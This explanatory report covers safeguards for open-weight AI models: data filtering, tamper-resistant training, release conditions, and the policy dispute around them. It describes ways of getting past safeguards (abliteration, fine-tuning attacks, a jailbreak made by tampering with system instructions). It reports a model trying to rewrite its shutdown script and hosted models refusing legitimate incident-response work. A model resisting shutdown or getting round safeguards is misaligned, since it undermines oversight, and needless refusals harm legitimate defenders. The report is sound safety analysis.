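Someone who removes a model's refusals gains access to the information it contains, so they gain less if it contains little about biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models from scratch with and without text on hazardous biology. The researchers came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

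Their screening process has three steps:

1. A language model reads 24,453 documents on hazardous biology and draws up a list of telling terms.
2. A simple program searches every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two go straight into the training data. About 92% of the documents pass at this point, which keeps the process cheap.
3. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, reads the rest. It keeps harmless documents, such as an ordinary biology article, and removes those that it scores as hazardous.

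The classifier needed an estimated 0.83% of the computing power used to train the model, and the whole screening run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors. For the main body of training data, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the total. When they compared both approaches in the final phase of training, the word search alone removed 9.4% of documents and adding the classifier cut this to 5.0%, so nearly half of what the word search caught was probably harmless.

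The resulting models had 6.9 billion parameters. They did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of hazardous biology. They showed no loss of ability in unrelated areas, including reading comprehension, common sense and 53 academic subjects outside biology.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the missing knowledge back into the filtered models. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, whereas safeguards added after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly disabled a safeguard added after the main training. Filtering therefore offers some protection against accidental loss of the safeguard as well as deliberate attack.

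In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. The data may be a bigger obstacle. The hazardous biology documents came from a research project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and they are fairly harmless stand-ins for truly dangerous material. Collecting the real material could take more money and expertise, but O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how much.

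Filtering is clearly weaker when the prompt contains the missing information. Filtered models did well on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Filtering removes facts from a model's memory, but the model can still use facts it is given, and a system with web search can look up the missing ones. A user could often do the same search without the model, which limits how much extra help it gives, though a model may be faster at finding and combining sources.

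A second safeguard, circuit breaking, helped here. It is extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, and filtered models that had also been through it did badly even with the abstract in the prompt. But none of the combinations held up when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text. Training on false information about hazardous biology did not improve on filtering, and often increased the model's test scores.

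All of these models were small, had no chat training, and were less capable than popular models of the same size. The tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack. Casper and colleagues note that larger models, which learn more from fewer examples, might need more extensive filtering. But the AI Security Institute reports that Anthropic has also reduced harmful abilities through filtering while keeping useful ones. The institute, which helped run the Deep Ignorance experiments, ranks data filtering among the most important safeguards for open weights.

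### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI got a less encouraging result from gpt-oss. It filtered the model's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. It then compared gpt-oss with its closed o4-mini, which had similar general ability but had not had the same reduction. If the reduction had worked, gpt-oss should have been worse at biology. When neither model refused, gpt-oss did about as well at biology as expected from its general ability. OpenAI concluded that filtering had not brought "easy wins".

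The two findings are compatible. OpenAI kept about half of the text in the datasets it reduced, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the whole subject. A model may learn a fact from only a few mentions, so removing half the text can leave most of the knowledge in place. The tests also differed. OpenAI's included tasks such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which depend on reasoning and general science as well as on hazardous facts.

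O'Brien and colleagues also ran the better controlled experiment. Their filtered and unfiltered models had the same design and amount of training, while gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many ways besides filtering. However, gpt-oss is much closer to the models that people use. The safest reading is that thorough filtering can work in a small model, and that partial filtering in a large one may not. OpenAI saw a possible advantage in its result, which is that attackers may not gain much quickly by putting biology text back in.

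Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model doesn't need precise facts to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. The details of a biological process, however, appear in a small share of documents and are hard to guess.

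### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to protect a model after it has learned something dangerous. In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly attacks a copy of the model, measures how harmful the copy becomes, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. The developer also keeps training the model on useful tasks during this process. Few developers report using this method.

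In its general form, the objective is:

minimise over θ: L(θ) + λ · max over a in A of H(a(θ))

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and L(θ) is its error on useful tasks. A is the set of simulated attacks, a(θ) is the model after attack a, and H measures its harmful ability. The developer sets λ according to how much resisting attacks matters compared with keeping the model useful. The developer looks for weights that make the model good at useful tasks but leave it with little harmful ability after the worst attack in A. Some methods average over the attacks instead of using the worst one.

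The main weakness is that the training covers only the attacks in A, and a real attacker can choose a different one. Casper and colleagues observe that existing methods train against a narrow range of attacks. If λ is high, the model may also become worse at ordinary work, because harmful and useful abilities often overlap.

Independent tests have mostly been disappointing. Casper and colleagues found that inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples or steps. When other researchers attacked them, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps. In 2025 experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking, which has a similar aim, failed after training on Wikipedia articles.

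In a broader comparison, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and searched for the settings that did the most damage. It scored harmful answers from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability, since a broken model is of little use. The worst attack pushed all 21 models above 0.74.

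TAR, a well-known tamper-resistant method, protected best against the most damaging attack, lowering the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.88 to 0.76. But the protected model got only about 18% on the general ability test, compared with about 45% for the original, a loss few companies would accept for so little protection. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

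Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. None gave robust protection against full-strength attacks while keeping the model useful. A method called Booster did far better against a much weaker attack once they had tuned its settings, reducing Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Another defence, CRL, lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Tamper-resistant training may therefore be more useful against careless changes than against determined attackers. Seth and colleagues urge caution even there, because TAR and several similar methods barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning in their tests and did not carry over from one model family to another.

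Most of the models in *TamperBench* had 8 billion parameters or fewer. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with. The comparison covers only defences that rely on refusal, so it does not contradict the better results from data filtering.

### Why cyber skills are harder to filter

Biology suits filtering because a developer can remove a fairly distinct body of text and keep most of a model's commercial value. A coding assistant, for example, can do its job without knowing how a virus spreads between animals. Cyberattack skills are harder to filter out because a coding assistant must be able to read unfamiliar code, notice mistakes and work out what a program will do with unexpected input, and an attacker needs the same skills to break into a system.

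Casper and colleagues list the overlap between hacking and defence as an open problem for data filtering. A report on a software flaw can help readers repair it or exploit it. If a developer removed all such reports, its model might write less secure code and be less useful to people who protect hospitals from hacking. If it removed only working attack programs, the model could still learn much of the underlying skill from ordinary programming and debugging.

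The model can also get much of the information an attacker needs while it is working. An agent looking for a weakness can read the target's code, run a command and learn from the error message. As with the biology abstracts, filtering the training data cannot remove information that the model receives later.

Kimi K3.1 Pro did well on ExploitBench in Moonshot's own tests, even though the company had removed cybersecurity data from its training. Measuring how much ability the removal took away would require a version trained on the full data, but a good deal clearly remained.

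## Why does safety work lag behind release?

Few developers have explained why they publish so little safety work with their weights, so outsiders infer the reasons from what companies do. Five explanations are common. Engineers designed most safeguards for hosted models. Developers gain users from a release, while misuse harms other people. Dangerous-capability tests require specialists and time. Developers release new models quickly, and may copy abilities from stronger models without the safeguards. Finally, some developers may think the extra work would prevent little harm. More than one explanation can apply to the same company.

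### Safeguards built for hosted models

Most safeguards work only while a developer controls access to its model. The main exception is refusal training, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily, according to UK AISI. One method is abliteration, which means editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) counts hundreds of such versions even of gpt-oss, which OpenAI had tested more thoroughly than most. A company that expects abliterated copies of its model to appear soon after release has less reason to spend money on refusal training.

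No developer in Casper and colleagues' survey reported tamper-resistant training, because the tools for it are weak. Nine of the ten model families also had no reported tampering tests, but weak tools don't explain that, since OpenAI ran such tests with existing methods. Developers also don't need new tools to state which version of a model they tested and what went wrong.

Some of the tools are better than their rate of use suggests. Stephen Casper argued in a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that existing methods could meaningfully reduce the risks. Filtering hazardous biology from training data is the best-supported example. Özcan and colleagues concede that tamper-resistant designs have flaws, but they think it is far too early to give up on them and want developers to invest more. The tools may therefore be immature partly because the companies that could improve them have spent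 little on doing so.

### Who gains from a release and who pays for misuse

A strong new model brings its developer immediate attention and, in MiniMax's case, a jump in its share price. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, writes that Chinese open-weight developers have taken every opportunity for easy marketing wins over the past year or two, and gives the launch of GLM-5.2 as an example. Z.ai opened the model to subscribers on Saturday 13 June, an unusual day for a launch. Lambert thinks it wanted to exploit anger at Anthropic over hidden safeguards that affected AI researchers, though he is guessing at its motives. Z.ai released the weights three days later, which left little time to learn from how people used the model.

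Safety work seems to bring much less attention than a release does, and popular models are no better documented than others. A dangerous ability can even help sell a model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 with a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in source code, just ahead of Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%. Defenders could see that score as a warning, but it could also attract customers.

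The harm from misuse falls largely on people and companies other than the model's developer. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators after AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The agents ran on OpenAI's closed models, so the problem is not limited to open weights. Hugging Face did not know at first which model was behind the attack, but OpenAI discovered the activity in its own systems. If the agents had run on downloaded weights, investigators might never have identified the model, in which case its developer would have faced little damage to its reputation.

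This makes uneven rewards a plausible cause, but the evidence is circumstantial. It shows what companies gain from a release and what they can avoid paying for, but not that any of them cut a test for that reason.

### Whether money explains the difference

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 to do more safety testing. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of its release, without presenting comparable evaluations. DeepSeek is a startup, so it may have lacked staff, but Alibaba is one of China's largest companies and is planning data centres on a scale few others can afford.

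Other comparisons also suggest that a lack of money is not the main cause. Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA are far richer than OpenAI, but Casper and colleagues found no mention of tampering tests for the three companies' open-weight models. Thinking Machines Lab, a startup, held back the weights of Inkling 2 Small until outside testers had finished. The non-profit EleutherAI helped to show that thorough data filtering can take less than 1% of the computing power used in training. These are only a few cases, and a parent company's wealth is a crude measure of what one team can spend. Google's Gemma 3 team may have had a small safety budget. They may also have thought that a small model needed less testing.

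The cost of safety testing depends heavily on the test. At DeepSeek's advertised prices, ten long runs with V4-Pro on AISI's simulated company network would cost about $12. Building the network and interpreting the results require specialists, but a developer can let a government institute test its model before release, as happened with Kimi K3.

Outsiders can find serious problems on modest budgets. CBS News reports that Mindgard, a company that sells protection for AI systems, took a week to jailbreak Moonshot's Kimi 2.6. A researcher interfered with the model's system instructions and got it to respond as if it were running in a secure test environment. The model then produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. Mindgard reported the problem to Moonshot and said it had received no answer. Moonshot may have worked on a fix without replying, but acknowledging the report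 would not have required a large budget.

Biological risks are harder to test. An uplift trial of laboratory work needs participants, biologists and weeks of time, and a small developer may have none of these. A lack of resources could well explain why such a company runs no trial, but it is a poor explanation for why a large company reports nothing, or why a model card leaves out tests the developer did run.

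### Fast releases and copied abilities

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. It could move this quickly because it made the new model entirely by fine-tuning the old one. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 came out a month after the weights and four weeks before GLM-5.3, so a company that waited for the assessment before adopting GLM-5.2 soon had a newer model to consider, without an independent assessment of it.

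Fast progress can also surprise the developer. Z.ai rewarded GLM-5.3 in training for finding security flaws, but the model also became much better at exploiting them. In Z.ai's tests, its score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, more than the company had intended. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also admits in *The Defender's Window* that his company "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models.

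Closed developers also release new models every few months, yet companies such as Anthropic still publish much longer safety documents, so speed alone can't explain the gap. Releasing a model too early does more harm with open weights, though, because a closed developer can still add a filter the following week.

Distillation, which means using one model's outputs to train or improve another, could make the problem worse. It can be legitimate, and Thinking Machines Lab did it openly with Kimi K2.5. Distillation can transfer abilities with much less computing power than training from scratch, but it does not transfer the original developer's filters and monitoring. The new model learns to refuse requests only if the copied answers include refusals or the new developer adds its own.

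Several people accuse Chinese developers of copying American models this way. Researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Axios reported this as a possibility, and Z.ai did not respond to its request for comment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in a post on the company's website that industrial-scale distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones. Anthropic would benefit from the crackdown he wants because it sells models that others might copy.

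Even if Graphistry is right, copying would not explain GLM-5.2's weak safeguards. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests in CAISI's tests, so it had learned to refuse. The idea that distillation removes safeguards will remain conjecture until researchers train similar models with and without distillation and publish a comparison of their refusals.

### The argument that extra safeguards prevent little harm

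A developer may also leave out safeguards because it thinks they would make little difference. The best argument for this view is based on marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models and other sources already allow. If a criminal can get the same instructions from a textbook or another model, withholding one more model may not protect anyone.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess this risk. For a ransomware attack on a hospital, it would work roughly as follows:

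1. Identify the threat: who would attack, and how they would use the model.
2. Establish the existing risk, such as what the attackers could do with search engines, closed models and tools they can buy.
3. Establish the existing defences, such as backups, software updates and police work.
4. Look for evidence that the open model makes the attack easier, cheaper or more common than it already is.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
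6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was too incomplete to establish the marginal risk for many kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their method guards against the common error of assuming that a harm is new because a model can do it. Developers still need to test a new model, because the fourth step requires evidence of what the model adds, and only tests can provide it. OpenAI used this kind of reasoning when it concluded from its tampering tests that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models.

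The most prominent recent defence of open weights is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the release of Kimi K3 prompted the campaign, and the Trump administration had been considering action against open models. Microsoft and NVIDIA were among the first to sign. State of AI noted at the time that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed, but Google and OpenAI did so later. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

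The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of published weights, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that closed models are not inherently safe, because attackers can breach them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. If everyone depends on a few such models, one failure can affect many people. Since attackers already use advanced AI, the signatories want defenders to have models of comparable ability. They also expect open access to help more researchers find weaknesses and develop safeguards.

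Many signatories have a financial interest in open weights. State of AI points out that NVIDIA would sell more processors if thousands of companies ran their own models than if a few providers served everyone. Microsoft sells access to both open and closed models. But OpenAI signed too, even though it earns most of its money from closed models. So did Amazon, which State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) identifies as Anthropic's largest investor.

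The letter is weak evidence that developers think safety work is unnecessary. Its signatories oppose a ban but favour rigorous evaluation and red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), and they ask for public investment in evaluation tools. Seven of the sixteen companies behind the best-known open-weight families signed it. None of the seven Chinese companies among the sixteen did, so it provides little evidence of DeepSeek's or Alibaba's views.

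### What Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2

Hugging Face provided the strongest practical example for this side of the argument. After the intrusion in July, it wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attackers' actions from a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant giving a model large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The guardrails on the Claude models it tried first could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and Fortune (2026) reports that Opus and Fable "refused a large part of that work".

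Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The model helped establish a timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also meant that Hugging Face didn't have to send the attack data or the credentials to an outside provider, which would have been an advantage even if the closed models had done the analysis.

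Hugging Face hosts open models, so it gains when people use them. According to The Next Web, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded from the incident that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In its own, more cautious account, the company advises defenders to have a capable model checked and ready before an incident, and adds that the experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

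The incident shows that refusals can obstruct legitimate work and that a capable open-weight model can get around the problem, but not that testing or documenting GLM-5.2 was unnecessary. Neither publishing a detailed safety report nor removing virology from the model's training data would have slowed the investigation. These measures might even have made it easier for Hugging Face to trust the model with such a sensitive task.

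### The replies

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, whose tests found no refusals in GLM-5.2, calls Delangue's claim overstated. He argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. SaferAI is a non-profit with no competing model to sell, but because it assesses AI risks, it benefits when people take them seriously.

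Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses. He denies that Anthropic has ever advocated a ban. He disputes the claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In his example from biology, a sufficiently capable model might help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to settle such questions.

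Anthropic competes directly with open-weight developers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition". Amodei replies that he does not support banning American companies from using Chinese models, because a ban would protect American developers but would not stop criminals. However, he does support chip controls, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

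Brockman's reply is mainly about how little time defenders have. OpenAI had limited its strongest cyber abilities to trusted defenders, but other companies then released open-weight models that were only a few months behind. In August he warned that the next one seemed "likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3. He urges companies to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers find them, and offers vetted defenders a closed OpenAI model for investigating incidents. That model could have helped with Hugging Face's problem without open weights, but Hugging Face would have had to send its logs off its own servers. Brockman also has a commercial interest in his advice, since most of the tools he recommends are OpenAI's, though he mentions that competitors exist. OpenAI publishes open-weight models as well, so its interests are mixed.

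The programmer antirez shares the worry about powerful AI but rejects Amodei's emphasis. He considers open weights the mildest of the main risks and expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory, during the testing of a new model. The attack on Hugging Face began that way. But a larger danger elsewhere doesn't determine how much testing a developer's own release needs.

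### Which parts of the dispute are factual

Whether open-weight models add to the danger from cyberattacks is a factual question whose answer can change within months. After the July attack, Epoch AI judged that open-weight models did not yet have the relevant level of cyber ability. Joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 supported this judgment, since the model never reached the most serious stage of ExploitBench. By September, however, GLM-5.3 was building complete exploits almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests.

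The fair comparison for an open release is with the models attackers can actually get. Comparing it with the best closed model can make it look harmless. Anthropic, for example, had restricted access to Mythos Preview, so most criminals could not use it instead.

Özcan and colleagues call the standard used for gpt-oss a "moving target" because OpenAI compared the model with others already available. If each release made a certain attack 10% easier than the one before, every developer could truthfully call its contribution small, but the attack would be almost twice as easy after seven releases.

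It is less clear whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models in practice. Lawfare reports that attackers cannot just ask an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign, but that such models speed up the work of experts. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks GLM-5.2 removed a serious obstacle for criminals, who could now run a capable agent privately on eight processors. He also predicts a black market in access to such models. Hugging Face, however, argues in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* that open development lets many people share the work of finding, checking and repairing flaws. A few striking incidents cannot settle the question, but researchers could test these claims by measuring how quickly attackers exploit new flaws and how quickly defenders repair them.

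Amodei's claim about biology can also be tested in principle, but doing so would require uplift trials. Most of the evidence on GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss instead comes from tests of the models' knowledge and reasoning.

Even with complete data, people who agree on the risks could still disagree about how much to fear the concentration of AI in a few companies, or about who has to produce evidence first. The signatories want restrictions tied to demonstrated harm, while Amodei wants developers to test before release.

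### Which explanations the evidence supports

Z.ai's change in release practice over the summer is the most informative case because it allows a comparison within one company. In June, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 three days after launch, with no results on cyber ability and no safety framework. In August, it published GLM-5.3's hacking scores and, as Axios reports, delayed the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Z.ai's budget and the available tools probably didn't change much in those two months. But the model had become better at hacking, and Kimi K3 and the attack on Hugging Face had drawn attention to the danger.

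This suggests that Z.ai could do more safety work once it saw a strong enough reason. It fits the view that incentives and beliefs about risk matter more than money, at least for a company of Z.ai's size. The delay also did not cost Z.ai much, because it could sell access to GLM-5.3 and publish the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash while it held back the weights of GLM-5.3.

The same case also supports the explanation that the tools are immature. The delay did not produce lasting safeguards, since Anthropic later removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals by altering the weights. Of the five explanations, this one has the best direct evidence, but it explains missing protections much better than missing tests and documents. Fast releases probably make both problems worse.

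Claims about what individual companies believed are mostly conjecture. OpenAI explained why it considered gpt-oss safe to release, but Alibaba and DeepSeek presented no comparable evaluations for the models they released soon afterwards. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the two companies kept the results private, lacked the staff to run the tests or saw no need for them.

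## What conditions do developers now set before releasing weights?

OpenAI set conditions for releasing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, and Thinking Machines Lab, Z.ai, Tencent, Moonshot and DeepSeek followed in the second half of 2026. Some developers tested their models against a written threshold, while others paused or weakened the model before release. The value of such a condition depends on what the developer tested, what it compared the results with, who checked them, and whether any result would have stopped the release.

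| Release | What the developer tested or changed | Basis for comparison | Who checked | What could stop the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Biology and cyber abilities after hostile fine-tuning | A fixed threshold, o3 and existing open-weight models | An internal safety group; outside reviewers of the method | Reaching the threshold |
| Inkling models, from July 2026 | Safety of the model and readiness of its surroundings | – | Outside testers, for Inkling 2 Small | A bad answer to either question |
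| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Cyber abilities and controls, during a two-week delay | – | Security partners | Z.ai's own judgement |
| Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Reduced cyber abilities | – | Mainly the companies themselves | The companies' own judgement |
| DeepSeek's future models | Four risk areas, without service filters | Strongest open-weight model, leading hosted models and red lines | An internal ethics committee | A veto by the committee, or too small a safety margin at the frontier |

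### How OpenAI decided on gpt-oss

OpenAI fine-tuned a copy of gpt-oss for biology and hacking, then tested it to see how dangerous the model could become in the hands of a skilled attacker. Few criminals have training tools as good as OpenAI's, so this copy should have been close to the most dangerous version anyone could have made at the time.

OpenAI first checked whether the altered gpt-oss reached a fixed threshold, the "High" risk level in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model is High in biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is High in cybersecurity if it removes an existing obstacle to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025 that the company had already judged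 to be below High in both fields. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss was below High as well.

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. In biology, existing open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba performed nearly as well as the altered gpt-oss on most tests. OpenAI concluded that the release would improve open models' abilities in biology slightly at most.

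This second comparison is easy to get wrong, since an existing model may score badly only because it refuses to answer. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, found in its own tests that the altered gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 and worse than o3. But R1-0528 had refused many of the questions. When SecureBio fine-tuned R1-0528 too, it did about as well as the altered gpt-oss on average. A fair comparison therefore requires altering both models, because an attacker who can tamper with the new model can also tamper with the old one.

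SecureBio was also one of three outside reviewers of OpenAI's method, along with METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. The reviewers read a draft of the paper, received unpublished details of the tests and questioned the researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22, including nine of the urgent ones. Among other changes, it added a test on correcting laboratory procedures that the model could not have seen in training, and replaced an outdated virology test.

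The reviewers could improve the tests, but OpenAI decided whether to release the model. A High result would probably have stopped the release, because the Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model rated High. Few of the safeguards OpenAI uses for closed models would work once people had downloaded the weights.

OpenAI ran no uplift trial, and its test results reflect the attack methods of summer 2025. Fine-tuning methods and the tools around a model keep improving, so someone may get more capability from the same weights in 2027 than OpenAI did. The company could repeat its tests, but a worse result would come too late to change the decision to release the weights.

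### Waiting before release

Thinking Machines Lab decides whether to release weights by asking whether the model is safe and whether the environment it will be released into is ready. OpenAI mostly answered the first question with its tests of gpt-oss. The second matters because the same weights can do more harm in one month than in another. If a model can find a serious flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use, releasing the weights before the hospitals have installed a fix gives attackers an advantage. They would largely lose that advantage a few months later, once hospitals had installed the fix, even though the model itself would be no safer.

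The company's staged release helps answer both questions. The company monitors use through its API and hosts fine-tuning on its own servers, so it can see what people do with the model and how their training changes it. Meanwhile, vetted defenders can use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems.

Outside testing only works as a condition for release if the company is willing to stop the release partway. When Thinking Machines Lab held back Inkling 2 Small for outside testing, it planned a delay of only about a week. Testers could catch an obvious fault in that time, but defenders could do little with the findings before the weights were released.

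Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks and used the time to test the model with security partners, who may also have repaired flaws that the model found. Those repairs would have helped even if the weights were released unchanged.

However, Z.ai had no published safety framework at that point, so outsiders could not tell which result would have led it to keep the weights private. The delay also did not cover the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which later built a working exploit in Anthropic's tests. Defenders therefore had less than two weeks' protection against the whole family.

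Anthropic and the US government's CAISI both assessed GLM-5.3 only after its weights were public. If Z.ai had given either of them the model at the start of the delay, it would have learned how easily people could bypass the refusals in time to act on it. A company may hesitate to give an unreleased model to a competitor, but that objection does not apply in the same way to a government institute. Moonshot had already let two such institutes test Kimi K3 before publishing its weights.

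### Weaker cyber abilities

Tencent and Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before launching them in November. The export controls that China had proposed a month earlier may have been part of the reason.

Most of the public evidence for these reductions comes from the companies. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and in the company's own tests the model trailed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench. The removal would be expected to have this effect, but the model could also trail Astra for other reasons. It still scored more than twice as high as Kimi K3 had in the British and American tests. Different testers produced the two scores, but the set-up alone can hardly explain such a large increase. The reduction therefore did not stop the new model from becoming considerably better at hacking than Kimi K3.

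Agent Arena, which ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro independently, measures how well a model serves ordinary users, not how well it can hack. To check Moonshot's claim, a tester would have to run the downloaded weights on the same exploit tasks as earlier models, then fine-tune them on public hacking material to see how quickly the missing ability returned. The fine-tuning test matters most because, if a few hundred examples restored the ability, the reduction would affect honest customers more than attackers.

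Hy4's safeguards would be hardest to undo if Tencent changed the training data rather than adding a server filter or extra refusal training. The technical safety documents that Tencent promised with the weights could show which method it used.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek published the most detailed conditions on 3 December 2026, in a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. When it released its V3.2 model in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the accompanying documents. DeepSeek may still have run them, as South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* had reported in September 2025, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the company ran such tests internally.

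The new policy also qualifies a reported promise by giving DeepSeek a formal reason to keep a model private. *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, an article in the Russian newspaper АиФ that relies on secondhand accounts, reports that founder Liang Wenfeng told investors in July 2026 that the company would open even its most powerful models. The policy does not close any particular model, and DeepSeek still describes itself as committed to open weights.

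DeepSeek looks at four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale. Loss of control covers models that copy or improve themselves, or that people can no longer reliably steer or shut down. Liu reports that the policy separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. A model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to is a different problem from one that deceives them unprompted.

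In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with two others, the strongest open-weight model and the leading models that companies offer only through a hosted service. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the three levels that result:

- L1 means that the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model in that area. DeepSeek can publish the weights under its standard procedure.
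- L2 means that it matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the leading hosted ones. DeepSeek must then analyse how close the model comes to its red lines, the limits of acceptable risk. It must also reduce the risks, test the model without filters, consider a staged release and get the approval of its ethics committee.
- L3 means that the model matches or beats the leading hosted models. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if the analysis finds a safety margin below the red lines and the company documents it internally.

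The levels apply to each area separately, so a model that is mediocre overall can still face the strictest conditions if it excels at, say, writing exploits.

DeepSeek decides separately whether to host a model and whether to publish its weights. Before publishing weights, it repeats the tests in all four areas without the filters that run on its servers. A test by Concordia AI, published about a week before the policy, illustrates how much testing only the hosted service can miss. ChinaTechNews reports that, with the provider's guardrails on, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 12% of the time, compared with 40% with them off.

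### A hypothetical model

Suppose DeepSeek has finished a new model and scores it from 0 to 100 in each area. The numbers below are invented to show how the parts of the policy fit together. DeepSeek itself relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Leading hosted model | New model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 50 | 75 | 60 | L2 |
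| Chemical and biological risks | 45 | 70 | 40 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 40 | 55 | 57 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 50 | 25 | L1 |

1. DeepSeek assesses the model as a hosted service, with its filters on, and approves it. Customers can now use it through the website and the API.
2. For the weights, it switches the filters off and tests all four areas again.
3. The biological and loss-of-control results are at L1 and need no further analysis if the model passes the standard safety assessment.
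4. Cyberattacks are at L2. DeepSeek carries out a red-line analysis, reduces the risks where it can, considers a staged release and asks the ethics committee for approval.
5. Manipulation is at L3, so the weights stay private unless DeepSeek can document a sufficient margin there.

Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) defines the margin as the distance between the risk that remains after protective measures and the limit that the company considers unacceptable:

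margin = red line − remaining risk

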